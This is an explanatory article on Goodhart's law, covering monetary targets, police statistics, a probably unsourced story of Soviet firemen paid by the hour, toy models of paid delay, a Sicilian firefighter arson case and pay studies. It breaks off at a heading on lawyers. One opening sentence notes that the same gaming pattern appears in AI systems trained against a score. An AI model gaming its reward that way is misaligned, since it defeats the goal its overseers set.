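# How agents adapt to an explicit criterion: Goodhart's law and the Soviet firemen paid by time

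## Goals, measures and rewards

According to a story about the Soviet Union in the 1920s, firemen began to work more slowly when the authorities paid them by the time they spent on the job. Hours at a fire are a reasonable sign of how much work a crew has done, but not once the crew's pay depends on them. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When people are rewarded according to a measure, they change what they do to suit it, and the measure no longer shows what it used to. Researchers have described the pattern in central banking, policing and teaching, and more recently in AI systems trained against a score.

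### The terms, applied to a fire

The *goal* is what the person setting the reward wants, here fires put out quickly with little damage. A city cannot easily pay for that directly, because nobody can observe how much of a street would have burned under a worse crew. So it uses a *measure*, an observable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as hours spent at a fire. A *criterion* is a measure together with the rule that turns it into reward or punishment. "Two roubles for every hour at a fire" and "two roubles off the bonus for every hour at a fire" are criteria based on the same measure, but the first encourages the crew to stay longer and the second to finish sooner. The city, which has the goal and sets the criterion, is the *principal*, and the crew, which does the work and collects the reward, is the *agent*.

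The *marginal reward* is the extra reward for one more unit of the measure. A fireman paid two roubles for each hour at a fire earns 200 roubles in a month when he spends a hundred hours at fires, and another hour would earn him two more. On a fixed salary of 200 roubles a month he would earn the same, but the marginal reward for another hour would be zero.

A *perverse incentive* is a criterion that rewards the agent for working against the goal. Hourly pay at fires is a perverse incentive wherever the crew can make a fire last longer. Many bad criteria are not perverse in this sense. A bonus for a shiny fire engine leads the crew to waste time polishing, but it doesn't reward them for letting a house burn. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example of a perverse incentive. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part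 of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students then have a reason to ask any question, including ones that disrupt the lesson.

The *Goodhart effect* is the weakening or reversal of the link between a measure and its goal once somebody optimises the measure (adjusts behaviour to raise it). Unlike a perverse incentive, which one can often spot by reading the rule, a Goodhart effect shows up only afterwards, in the data.

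### Goodhart on money

Goodhart's original case concerned monetary policy, not wages. Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England, tells the history in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog posted without saying where it came from. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to bring down inflation and chose the quantity of money as a more immediate measure to guide policy. There are several ways to count it, depending on which bank deposits one includes, and each country picked the count (the "monetary aggregate") that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in current prices, and hence with inflation.

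Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes an earlier Bank of England paper which concluded that its equations explained past movements in the money stock well enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". But in 1971 the authorities changed the system on which those equations were based. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that the London clearing banks had until then run a cartel with official support, and that the reform encouraged them to compete. The part of the reform meant to control credit was notably less successful, and at the end of 1973 the authorities partly returned to direct controls. By then the Bank was publicly admitting that the old relationships no longer held.

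Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* reports that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without a worked-out theory like the one the economist Robert Lucas soon supplied for a similar idea.

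The evidence was only suggestive, because an oil shock, a property boom and bust, and wildly varying interest rates would have disturbed any monetary relationship in 1973 and 1974. Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst in exactly the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. But some of this would have happened even without targets, because a relationship chosen for fitting best among several fits partly by chance, and that part of the fit would not have lasted.

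Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the remark concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, not spurious correlations. If the authorities change those institutions or start relying on the regularity, the people whose behaviour produced it will behave differently. Banks could do so easily because, according to an encyclopaedia cited by McIntyre (2000), financial institutions can readily devise new types of asset that fall outside the official count.

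Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between two series of figures, and about forecasts that fail when it does not hold. The relationship can break down without anyone lying, and no one was paid a bonus based on the money supply. The principal may also adapt. Goodhart observes that authorities that have announced a target want to show that they have met it, and may ignore suspected manipulation of the figures by the banks they regulate.

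### Campbell on social indicators

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to the subject from programme evaluation, the business of finding out whether a social policy has worked. In Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, he put forward what he called "pessimistic laws". The more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely the indicator is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference, and Manheim thinks he probably found the idea first. (Many readers know the paper as Campbell (1979), from its later printing in a journal.)

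Campbell's statement contains two laws, one about the indicator and one about the work it measures. His best example for telling them apart is the police "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved, which some American jurisdictions used to judge their departments. An officer can improve the rate by not recording a citizen's complaint, or by recording it only after solving the case. This corrupts the indicator but need not make the police any worse at catching thieves. Using plea bargaining to improve the rate can also corrupt the work itself. Campbell reports the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's finding that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, since each confession cleared another case. Skolnick thought many of these confessions were false. As a result, courts hand out the wrong punishments, and the police stop looking for the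 real burglars in the falsely cleared cases.

Both routes are *gaming*, which means raising the measure, with knowledge of the criterion, in ways that do not serve the goal. Campbell's laws apply only where people have a stake in the figure and some power over it, whereas the monetary relationships in Goodhart's law can break down through thousands of ordinary business decisions.

Campbell's evidence was, as he said, "predominantly anecdotal", but one of his comparisons has some of the logic of an experiment. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to make political decisions.

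### "When a measure becomes a target"

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was rewording Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, which had paraphrased Goodhart's joke as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called it Goodhart's law. She credited Hoskin with the name. In Hoskin's view, the law follows inevitably from the modern practice of accountability, which he distinguishes from the older idea of responsibility for duties and things in one's charge.

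The law's content changed along the way. Strathern's example is the 2.1, the upper second-class degree that British employers and graduate schools look for. She argues that the more everyone expects a 2.1, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. If nearly all students get the same mark, it gives little information about any of them. This could happen because marking is lenient, but it could equally happen because universities taught the weaker students better. In that case, the measure has become bad because universities made progress towards their goal.

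Looser versions of Goodhart's law leave out the target. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. McIntyre compares it to the uncertainty principle in physics, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make the narrower claim that the disturbance comes from using the measure. Campbell's census, taken every ten years, remained a sound measure because officials mostly ignored it.

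### Less informative, less good, or worse than nothing

People who cite Goodhart's law against a target may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The *information claim* is that the measure is now less informative about the goal than it was before. The *shortfall claim* is that the goal is met less well than it would be under some better criterion. The *harm claim* is that the goal is met less well than it would be with no criterion at all.

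This example uses invented figures to show how far a measure can diverge from a goal. A city wants its four fire brigades to save as much as possible of every building that catches fire. The brigades also hold training drills. At first the city doesn't reward drills, then it pays a small bonus for each one, and later a large bonus.

| Brigade | No bonus | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
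| A | 2 drills, 20% saved | 10 drills, 70% saved | 20 drills, 35% saved |
| B | 4 drills, 40% saved | 10 drills, 80% saved | 20 drills, 45% saved |
| C | 6 drills, 60% saved | 12 drills, 80% saved | 24 drills, 45% saved |
| D | 8 drills, 80% saved | 12 drills, 70% saved | 24 drills, 35% saved |
| Average saved | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Correlation of drills with share saved | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With no bonus, the drill book is a perfect guide to performance, since the brigade that drills most also saves most. With the small bonus, an inspector can no longer pick out the best brigade from the book. Some of the new drills are a formality, and brigade D has replaced eight thorough sessions with twelve hurried ones and become worse at its job. The information claim is therefore true, but the harm claim is false, because the brigades that hardly trained before now do, and the average share saved has risen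 from 50% to 75%.

Whether there is a shortfall depends on what else the city could have done. If an inspector grading drills on unannounced visits would have raised the average to 85%, the small bonus does ten points worse than that better criterion, but still twenty-five points better than having no criterion. Under the large bonus, the crews drill so much that they reach real fires tired and late, and all three claims hold. The correlation between drills and results is zero under both bonuses, so someone who looked only at that correlation could not tell the helpful policy from the harmful one.

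The large bonus differs from the small one only in *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly behaviour adjusts to raise the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the problem as the point at which a metric that can improve a system is used so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", and then sorts such failures by their causes. Because the definition compares more and less pressure on the same metric, the metric may have done good earlier.

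Rewarding people by a measure can also cause harm when the measure loses no information. Suppose four fires last one, two, three and four hours, and each destroys ten thousand roubles' worth of property per hour. The city starts paying its firemen by the hour, and every fire now lasts twice as long. Hours still predict damage perfectly, at ten thousand roubles an hour, but the total damage has doubled.

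The harm claim is the hardest of the three to establish because it needs a baseline. Campbell cites an employment office where staff rated by cases handled conducted quick, ineffective interviews, and staff rated by people placed concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place. This is good evidence that each criterion changed behaviour and that a better one was worth looking for, but he gives no figures for how many people the office placed before the ratings began. Manheim credits metrics with real improvements in business, medicine and education. He applies the phrase "worse than doing nothing at all" only to incoherent metrics built on conflicting goals, and says it is often true of them.

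The story of the firemen implies that paying them by time did harm, because fires burned longer than they would have if pay had not depended on hours. A rise in the hours spent fighting fires would not be enough to support this, since a dry summer raises hours too. A better test would compare how quickly the same crews put out similar fires on hourly pay and on a flat wage.

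## The Soviet firemen paid by time

The story of the firemen paid by the time they spent on the job includes no city, wage rate or official's name, and it has no traceable source in English or Russian, such as a decree, union agreement, newspaper report or memoir. Until a source turns up, the story is useful mainly as a thought experiment about whether firemen paid this way would slow down, and under what conditions.

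The story may also come from a mistranslation. In English, a "fireman" can be a stoker, who shovels coal into the boiler of a locomotive or a factory. Russian has separate words for firefighter (*pozharny*) and stoker (*kochegar*), but a careless translation could have turned a complaint about slow stokers into a story about burning houses. This is only a guess, since the story about stokers has no source either.

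### The brigades and their pay

In December 1921, early in the New Economic Policy (the partial return to markets after the civil war), the Soviet government moved the cost of fire protection from the state budget to local ones. Фролова (2012), in *Организация противопожарной службы в Псковском крае (1917–1941 гг.)*, describes the effects around Pskov in north-western Russia. In January 1922 the provincial fire department in Petrograd told its districts, including the small town of Gdov, to replace three shifts with two. This raised each fireman's average working day from eight hours to twelve, with no extra pay for the added hours or for duty on holidays. In February the professional crews lost their state supplies, and by late June Gdov's brigade was down to four paid staff.

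Ukraine went through much the same decline. *Державне управління сферою пожежної безпеки в Україні у роки нової економічної політики* (Харламов and Чубіна, 2026) reports that local budgets had little money between 1921 and 1923. Professional brigades had to finance themselves, many firemen lost their jobs, and some brigades closed. The government agreed to restore central funding only for Kyiv, Kharkiv and Odesa, and funding improved noticeably only from 1924.

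Neither history mentions pay by time at fires. Self-financing is the only detail that could support the story, because a brigade that has to cover its own costs might bill for its work, perhaps by the hour. But Харламов and Чубіна describe no such charges.

Зеркаль (2019), in *Пожежна охорона УСРР в роки непу*, gives wages, presumably monthly, for firemen in Mykolaiv, a port in southern Ukraine. The chief of a crew received 46 roubles, including a 25% supplement for holidays and days off, and an axeman, an ordinary member of the crew, received 22 roubles and 12 kopecks. Зеркаль adds that a man could not fully live on such pay without other work. The holiday supplement is the closest thing to pay by time in any of these accounts, and it depended on the calendar rather than on fires. Фролова writes that firemen around Pskov in the 1930s received a basic salary, a "bread supplement" and various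 cash additions. American city firemen were also on salaries, and *Salary Trends* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1965) follows their pay scales from 1924.

Some other Soviet wages did depend partly on hours. Shilnikova (2013), in *Evolution of Labour Motivation for Textile Workers in Soviet Russia (1918-1929)*, studied the archives of a large textile factory in Yaroslavl. In December 1920 the factory began to pay part of its wages in goods, mostly food, according to hours worked and output above the norm. The rule caused discontent because it ignored skill, and in 1921 the factory switched to a formula based on skill, days worked and productivity. A Soviet employer of the period could therefore have based wages partly on hours and dropped the rule within a year, which might explain why any similar experiment at a fire station left no trace.

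Any such rule would have applied to only a small minority of the people who fought fires. By Фролова's figures, the professional crews of nine towns in the Pskov and Velikiye Luki districts had 126 members in 1926–27. In May 1928 the Pskov district alone had 14,411 volunteers in 386 fire squads, who protected their own villages.

The story could still be true. Local budgets allowed local pay rules, and these histories focus more on how the authorities organised the brigades than on how they calculated wages. But a nationwide policy of paying firemen by the hour at fires would probably have left some trace in the histories.

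### Hours at a fire and hours on shift

"Paid by the time they spent on the job" can mean paid for each hour at a fire or for each hour on shift. Only the first rewards delay, because a crew that takes longer at a fire earns more. If firemen are paid for each hour on shift, a man on a twelve-hour shift receives twelve hours' pay however many of those hours he spends at fires. As with a fixed salary, he earns nothing extra for another hour at a fire.

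The end of the shift is an exception. If a fire breaks out at eleven in the morning and the shift ends at noon, a crew that gets overtime has a reason to still be there at three. Under a rule like Petrograd's, which left the extra hours unpaid, the crew has no such reason and would rather hand over and go home.

If the story grew out of something real, the firemen were more likely paid by the shift, as is usual for time wages, than by the hour at fires. Shift pay needs only a roster, whereas pay by the hour at fires needs someone to time every fire. Firemen on shift pay might still have worked slowly, because nothing rewarded them for being quick, but they would probably have worked at whatever pace they found comfortable. Pay by the hour at fires would have given them a reason to go slower than that.

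### How long the crew stays

A small model shows how large the difference can be. All its numbers are invented. A fire needs two hours of work. The city pays the crew 1 rouble for every hour at the scene, and every hour that the fire burns does 50 roubles of damage. The crew can make the job last longer, but staying is tedious, and increasingly so. A stay of T hours costs the crew the equivalent of 0.1(T − 2)² roubles in tedium: 10 kopecks for one extra hour, 40 for two, and 2.50 roubles for five. The crew's net gain from the fire is its pay minus the tedium:

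T − 0.1(T − 2)²

The crew stays as long as pay rises faster than tedium. Pay rises by 1 rouble an hour throughout. Tedium rises by 0.2(T − 2) roubles an hour, which is zero at the two-hour mark and grows from there. The two rates are equal when 0.2(T − 2) = 1, which gives T = 7.

So the crew goes home after seven hours. Its 7 roubles in wages, minus 2.50 roubles' worth of tedium, leave it with 4.50, compared with 2 if it had finished on time. The delay gains the crew 2.50 roubles and costs the city 250 in damage and 5 in extra wages. On shift pay, the crew would receive nothing for the extra hours and would leave after two hours.

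Cutting the wage shortens the delay but doesn't end it. At w roubles an hour the crew stays 5w hours too long, so at half a rouble an hour the fire still burns for an extra two and a half hours. This assumes that the crew barely minds the first extra minutes. If the crew were willing to give up at least a rouble an hour to avoid the smoke from the start, it would leave on time.

The result changes much more once the crew cares about the damage. Suppose it counts each rouble of damage as a loss of 2 kopecks of its own. An extra hour of burning, which does 50 roubles of damage, then counts as a loss of 1 rouble and exactly cancels the hour's pay. Any tedium at all makes leaving the better choice, so the delay vanishes.

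The crew stops delaying once the weight it gives to damage reaches the ratio of its hourly pay to the hourly damage, which is 1 to 50 here. This condition is harder to meet for smaller fires because they do less damage an hour. The table adds a shed fire that also needs two hours but does only 5 roubles of damage an hour.

| Weight the crew gives to damage | Hours at the house fire | Hours at the shed fire |
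|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 2% | 2 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |

A crew with a modest conscience will therefore put out a house fire promptly but spend hours on a burning shed. Records of small fires are the first place to look for the effect of hourly pay. Many of the call-outs would be long, but the total damage might be slight.

If the Mykolaiv figures are monthly, an axeman on three shifts worked about 240 hours for his 22 roubles, or roughly 9 kopecks an hour. The rate of 1 rouble an hour would then pay about eleven such men, which is a plausible crew. No similar figure supports the 50 roubles of damage. It would be far too low for a large warehouse, where even less concern for the damage would be enough to stop the firemen from delaying.

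### Whether the premises hold

The explanation holds only if pay rises with time at the fire, the crew controls that time, delay is hard to detect, and the crew cares little about the damage.

Nobody has documented that the firemen's pay rose with time at fires. Even where such a rule existed, a cap on paid hours would weaken its effect. If the city paid for no more than three hours at a fire, the crew in the model would leave after three, and the extra damage would fall from 250 roubles to 50. But the cap would do harm at a fire that needed six hours, because the crew would work the last three unpaid.

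The crew can make a call-out longer in two ways. It can fight the fire slowly, or it can put the fire out in two hours and spend five more damping down embers and checking the roof. Either way, it earns 7 roubles. The second way also games the measure, but it costs the city 5 roubles in extra wages and causes no extra damage, so a crew that cared even slightly about the building would choose it.

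Much therefore depends on when paid time ends. If the city pays until the crew leaves the scene, it mostly pays for idle hours. If it pays only until the last flame is out, the crew can earn more only by keeping the fire going, which makes this stricter rule more dangerous. Under this rule, pay is also limited by how long the fire can burn. A wooden house that burns to the ground in three hours yields at most three hours of pay, unless the fire spreads next door.

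A crew that stays at a fire after putting it out isn't available if a second one breaks out. In 1926–27, according to Фролова, the professional crews in the towns around Pskov had only 43% of their planned strength. A report from the town of Ostrov, from about 1930, describes at most two men on duty at a time, and equipment so worn that it fell off the carts on the way to fires. In such a town, the crew that stayed too long might have been the only one. But fires there would also have lasted a long time however the firemen were paid, and a visitor who knew only that they earned an hourly wage could easily have blamed the wage.

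Dawdling is easiest to detect at big fires. When a grain elevator burned in Mykolaiv in April 1923, two hundred of its workers helped to fight the fire, the head of the Ukrainian government visited the site, and a government commission blamed the fire on "counter-revolutionary persons". Hundreds of people would have seen a crew dawdle there, and the crew might have been accused of something much worse than laziness. At a shed fire on the edge of town, the only witness may be the owner, who doesn't know how long the job should take. Even an expert can rarely tell from a single fire whether seven hours was too long, but can more easily see that one crew's fires last twice as long as another's over a year.

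The risk of punishment doesn't have to be large. If each extra hour carries a one-in-ten chance of a 10-rouble fine, the expected cost is 1 rouble an hour. This again cancels the pay, so the crew in the model leaves on time.

The remaining premise, about the crew's concern for the damage, is probably the weakest. A weight of 2% is a small amount to expect from someone who has chosen to run into burning buildings. The village volunteers around Pskov had a more direct reason to care, because the next house to catch fire might be their own. *Vital signs the power of not being too clear*, a column on incentives in The Conversation, lists emergency workers among the people who often do more than the job requires because of "intrinsic motivation", meaning they value the work for its own sake.

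A fireman who likes his work may not want a fire to end quickly. The Moscow Times' *Fighting Fires for the Rush, Not the Money* profiles Andrei, a deputy captain in post-Soviet Moscow who had thought of quitting over his salary of $1,000 a month. He stayed because he could not live without fires, and says he likes the job "simply for the opportunity to work at good fires". Such a man may hate to see a building lost, in which case hourly pay would hardly affect him. But he may also find the hours at a fire less tedious than the model assumes. If tedium is only half as strong and he gives the damage no weight, the crew stays for twelve hours instead of seven. We can't tell from one interview which is more common, and Andrei was salaried, so he had no financial reason to delay.

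Mykolaiv's firemen needed side jobs because their wages were low, and a fireman who has other work loses income from it when a fire runs on into his free time. If the crew could earn 60 kopecks an hour between them at other work, an hour at the fire would be worth only 40 kopecks more, and the delay after the end of the shift would shrink from five hours to two. During the shift, when they could not take other work, they would be as tempted to delay as before.

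### Other ways to pay the crew

The city could avoid paying for delay by basing the crew's pay on something other than hours at fires. But each alternative would give the crew a different way to earn more, and so encourage them to distort their work in a different way.

| Pay rule | What raises the crew's pay | Distortion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour at the fire | A longer stay | Slow work, or idling after the fire is out |
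| Per fire | More fires | Leaving before the embers are cold, neglecting prevention, false alarms, arson |
| Flat salary | Nothing the crew does at a fire | As little effort as the chief will tolerate |
| By damage prevented | A higher estimate of what would have burned | Inflated valuations, neglect of cheap buildings |
| By absence of fires | Fewer recorded fires | Unreported fires, no reward for speed once a fire starts |

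Paying per fire seems at first to save the city money. If the city in the model pays a fixed 5 roubles for each house fire, the crew leaves after two hours and is better off than before, because it prefers 5 roubles without tedium to 7 with it. The city pays 2 roubles less in wages and avoids 250 roubles of damage.

The crew now profits from every additional fire. It has no reason to inspect chimneys, and if it leaves too early and the embers flare up again, it may collect a second fee. At worst, it can light fires itself, as police in Sicily accused a group of volunteer firefighters of doing. Hourly pay also creates that temptation, because a crew can earn more from additional fires even if it can't prolong the ones it has.

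A flat salary removes all of these temptations, along with any financial reason to do the job well. The Conversation's column attributes the end of the Soviet Union to this, saying that most people slacked off when they were paid the same either way. That is a very large claim to make in passing, and it applies poorly to a fire station, where colleagues and neighbours can see much of what firemen do.

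We can use the model to work out how much of the delay comes from each cause. Suppose a fire takes two hours to put out at full effort and three at the crew's comfortable pace. On a salary the crew takes three hours, and on hourly pay it takes eight. Of the six wasted hours, one comes from the lack of a reward for speed and five come from the reward for delay.

Paying by damage prevented comes closest to what the city wants. A crew that receives 2% of the value it saves loses 1 rouble for every hour the house burns, so it hurries. But the city has to estimate what would have burned without the crew. If the crew persuades the assessor to value a house at 2,000 roubles instead of 1,000, it gains 20 roubles, as much as it would by finishing twenty hours sooner. The crew will also prefer saving a merchant's shop to saving a row of huts.

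The amount that survives a fire is sometimes easy to estimate, as with grain, which can be weighed. Mykolaiv's elevator held 400,000 poods of grain (about 6,600 tonnes), of which 300,000 survived, but nobody knows how much would have survived without the brigade. A conference of Ukrainian firemen that year rewarded the crew with a place on a roll of honour, which did not depend on calculating how much they had saved.

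A city can also let whoever pays for fire damage run the fire brigade. According to Anderson's *The Development of Municipal Fire Departments in the United States*, London's fire insurers owned and ran the brigade that served the city until 1866. An insurer that has to pay for a burnt warehouse wants the fire out quickly even without a bonus, but it has less reason to care about uninsured buildings. It would also have the same problem as the city if it paid its firemen by the hour at fires.

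Paying for the absence of fires is the only rule in the table that gives the crew a clear reason to prevent them. But a good crew would lose its bonus in a dry summer, and once a fire has started, the deduction is the same whether the crew takes two hours or seven to put it out. The crew would also gain from not reporting small fires, much as Campbell's police officers improved their clearance rate by not recording complaints. The remedy is to have someone else count the fires. In Soviet Ukraine, as Харламов and Чубіна describe, the state insurance administration was responsible for registering fires, rather than the brigades.

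Soviet brigades did have a weak incentive to put fires out quickly, the opposite of the rule in the story. The decree of December 1921 that moved them onto local budgets also required the insurance institutions to give 20% of their net profit from fire insurance for the upkeep of local fire protection. There was more profit to share when a district's fires destroyed less. The money went to the service as a whole, so an ordinary fireman would hardly have noticed it in his wages.

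## What studies of hourly pay have found

Volunteer firefighters near Ragusa, in Sicily, worked under a rule much like the one in the Soviet story. The state paid them 10 euros an hour on calls and nothing while they waited at the station. In August 2017 the police accused fifteen of them of inventing emergencies and starting fires to collect the money.

### The volunteers of Ragusa

The case began in May 2015, according to a statement by the Polizia di Stato, Italy's national police. The provincial fire command had noticed oddities in the call-out sheets of the volunteer station at Santa Croce Camerina. One of the station's four shifts had gone out 120 times, compared with 40 for another. Some colleagues resented this, while others wanted to join the busy shift and earn more.

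The police describe three methods. Members of the squad rang the emergency number, sometimes from their own mobile phones, or had relatives and friends ring. The callers often reported stray animals, because an animal could have wandered off before anyone checked, and the crew would not have to account for any water. Most seriously, they set fire to rubbish bins and fields. The squad's leader would drive away from the station during a shift, light a fire or phone in a false report, and go back to wait for the call. A second police notice, Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, adds that a GPS tracker placed his car at fires a few minutes before the calls came in.

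The police arrested only one of the fifteen suspects, the leader, who was put under house arrest. Beswick (2017), in *Italian firefighters arrested on suspicion of arson*, wrongly reported fifteen arrests, as did a Guardian article quoted in the economics blog post *Principal-agent problems among Sicilian firefighters* (2017). The prosecutor wanted restrictions on all fifteen, but the judge refused for the other fourteen because their alleged offences were at least two years old. All fifteen were under investigation for fraud, and some also for arson. The police say almost all of them admitted responsibility when questioned, but there is no traceable report of a verdict.

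The squad was accused of creating more call-outs, not of working slowly. The police say that a bigger fire took longer to put out, which would have meant more pay, but they give no figures for how long the call-outs lasted. For someone paid by the hour, falsely reporting a stray dog is easier than fighting a real fire slowly, because it involves no smoke, danger or angry owner.

Hourly pay can't fully explain the difference between 120 call-outs and 40, because the other shifts at the station had the same pay rule. The rule gave dozens of volunteers a motive to invent call-outs, but as far as anyone knows only one squad did. The sums were also small. If the 80 extra call-outs lasted an hour each, a man who went on all of them made 800 euros. But the fraud came to light because the squad stood out so much, and a shift that invented five call-outs a year would probably have escaped notice.

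A similar case came up in northern Italy the same summer. A press report circulated by Conapo (2017), a firefighters' union, describes a firefighter in Pavia who admitted the charges against him, including a fraud charge over the modest pay he received for call-outs. In Adnkronos' *Incendi* (2017), the union's general secretary blamed a system that pays volunteers more when call-outs increase, and argued that real volunteers should work unpaid. His union may have had other reasons to object to paid volunteers, but his description of the incentive matches the police account.

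### Slack and paid delay

People on hourly pay may work slowly for two reasons. *Slack* is low effort by someone who would earn nothing extra by trying harder. *Paid delay* is making a job last longer to earn more. Firemen paid by the shift might show slack, while firemen paid for each hour at a fire would also have a reason for paid delay.

Slack and paid delay need different tests. Researchers can detect slack by comparing a fixed daily wage with pay for output. To detect paid delay, they have to study jobs where workers can add to their own paid hours, and compare hourly pay with a rule that pays nothing for extra hours. Well-known studies of hourly pay have mostly covered jobs with a fixed-length working day, so they are mainly evidence about slack.

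### Windscreens at Safelite

Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, paid its fitters by the hour until January 1994. Over the next year and a half, new management gradually moved them to piece rates of about $20 per window. If a fitter's piece-rate earnings for the week came to less than about $11 an hour, he received that hourly rate instead, so slow fitters did not lose pay. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analysed the company's computer records for 3,707 fitters over nineteen months.

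| Average per fitter | Hourly pay | Piece rates |
|---|---|---|
| Windows fitted in an eight-hour day | 2.69 | 3.23 |
| Labour cost per window | $44.48 | $35.23 |
| Monthly pay | $2,226 | $2,279 |
| Paid sick leave, hours a month | 0.60 | 0.25 |

These raw averages mix different people, places and seasons. For example, storms break windscreens, and the company introduced the scheme in its low-wage areas first. Lazear estimated that output rose by 36% after allowing for the month and year, and by 20% when he compared each fitter only with himself under the other pay rule. So a little more than half of the gain came from the same people fitting more windows. The rest came largely from changes in who worked at Safelite, although the order in which the company introduced the scheme may have contributed.

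The later published version, Lazear (2000), gives the total gain as 44%. Most of the difference from the earlier figure probably comes from converting logarithms to percentages. Lazear's regressions measure output in logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.36 corresponds to a rise of about 43% (e^0.36 ≈ 1.43). The same conversion turns the 20% figure for the same fitter into 22%. This fits Macmillan's *Lesson One*, a textbook chapter that divides the 44% about equally between harder work and a more productive workforce.

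The workforce changed because piece rates are worth more to a fast fitter than to a slow one. The monthly rate at which people left rose by about a fifth, though not among the most productive fitters. Sick leave fell almost entirely because people who took a lot of it left and the company hired people who took less. The fall in the total is therefore little evidence that hourly pay had been making staff ill.

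If a city stopped paying its firemen by the hour and its fires became shorter, part of the improvement might come from new recruits. The story is about how the same men respond to a rule, so the relevant figure from Safelite is the 20% for workers who stayed.

Lazear also found that the gain grew from 29% at the switch to 55% after a year. He took this as evidence against a Hawthorne effect, a temporary burst of effort that any change at work is supposed to produce. But the two figures are not for the same set of workers, and he acknowledged that the gain could have grown partly because weak fitters left at a faster rate.

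Paying per window could have encouraged careless work, so Safelite made a fitter replace any windscreen he had installed that broke, in his own time, and pay for the new glass before he took on more paid jobs. Under another arrangement, the company assigned the repair at random to someone in the same shop, who did it unpaid. Everyone knew who had done the original job, so a careless fitter soon heard from his colleagues. Both rules were workable because most faults showed up quickly. Lazear gives no count of faulty jobs before and after the switch, so it is hard to tell how well the rules worked. According to Macmillan's chapter, IBM paid programmers by the line of code, received a great deal of bad code, and went back to hourly wages.

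Under hourly pay, the lost time at Safelite was mostly slack. A fitter received eight hours' pay for an eight-hour day whether he fitted two windows or four. In Hall, Lazear and Madigan, *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, the company's head, John Barlow, complains that a windscreen takes an hour to fit, yet fitters paid for eight hours spent only two and a half of them fitting. His calculation leaves out travel, and fitters presumably spent some of the remaining time waiting for customers. They may also have been paid for some delay, since they averaged 19 hours of overtime a month and working slowly in the afternoon could lead to paid work in the evening. Separate overtime figures for the two pay rules would have helped to settle this, but Lazear does not report them.

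Hourly pay need not lead to much slack. As Lazear points out, an employer can require a minimum amount of work per hour and dismiss people who fall short. The employer could set exactly the right minimum if all workers were alike, but because they differ, any single minimum is too hard for the weakest and too easy for the best, who have no reason to exceed it. A fire chief who requires the engine to leave within two minutes uses the same method and has the same problem with a crew that could leave in one.

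Safelite did not assign the pay rules at random, and the new management made other changes around the same time. Lazear's adjustment for month and year removes the effects of changes that reached the whole company at once, but not of those that reached each area along with the piece rates. Safelite was also unusually well suited to piece rates, because its computers already counted windows for stock control. Lazear wrote that his results showed that the choice of pay system matters, "not that piece rates are good". Helper, Kleiner and Wang note that piece rates have declined in manufacturing in recent decades, which would be odd if most employers could gain as much as Safelite did.

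### An experiment with tree planters

A randomised experiment avoids some of these difficulties. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer, 2004) reports one at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that normally paid by the tree. Comparing pay records from such a firm would be misleading, because it tends to pay a fixed wage where the ground is unusual, and the ground also affects how many trees a worker can plant. An earlier study of payroll records, *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects*, found that simple regressions could only place the incentive effect between 5% and 32%.

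Shearer chose three blocks of land, each with similar ground throughout, and divided each into a part for piece rates and a part for fixed wages. Nine randomly chosen men planted under both pay schemes on every block they worked, in random order. They did not know they were in an experiment. The firm told them it had failed to agree a price per tree for some of the land, and none of them questioned this. The same person supervised them under both schemes. The firm checked the quality of the planting and found no difference between the two.

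Over 120 planter-days, half under each rule, the men averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. After weighting for the blocks, Shearer estimated the gain at about 20%, with a standard error of just under two percentage points. All nine men planted more on piece rates, but one planted only 15 more trees a day and another 407 more. The gain also ranged from 8% on one block to 31% on another. The close match with the 20% at Safelite is therefore partly luck, and 20% should not be treated as a universal figure.

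Shearer's experiment measured only slack, because he kept the working day the same length under both pay rules and a man who planted slowly on a fixed wage got no extra paid hours. Even on fixed wages, the slowest of the nine planters averaged 977 trees a day, which is far from doing as little as possible.

The experiment may overstate how much less workers would plant on a permanent fixed wage than on piece rates. The firm paid fixed wages on fewer than 1% of its planting days, and the planters knew each morning how they would be paid that day. Because planting is exhausting, they might have used a fixed-wage day to rest before returning to piece rates. People who take a job that pays by the tree may also respond more strongly to money than people who join a fire brigade.

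### Lawyers paid by the hour

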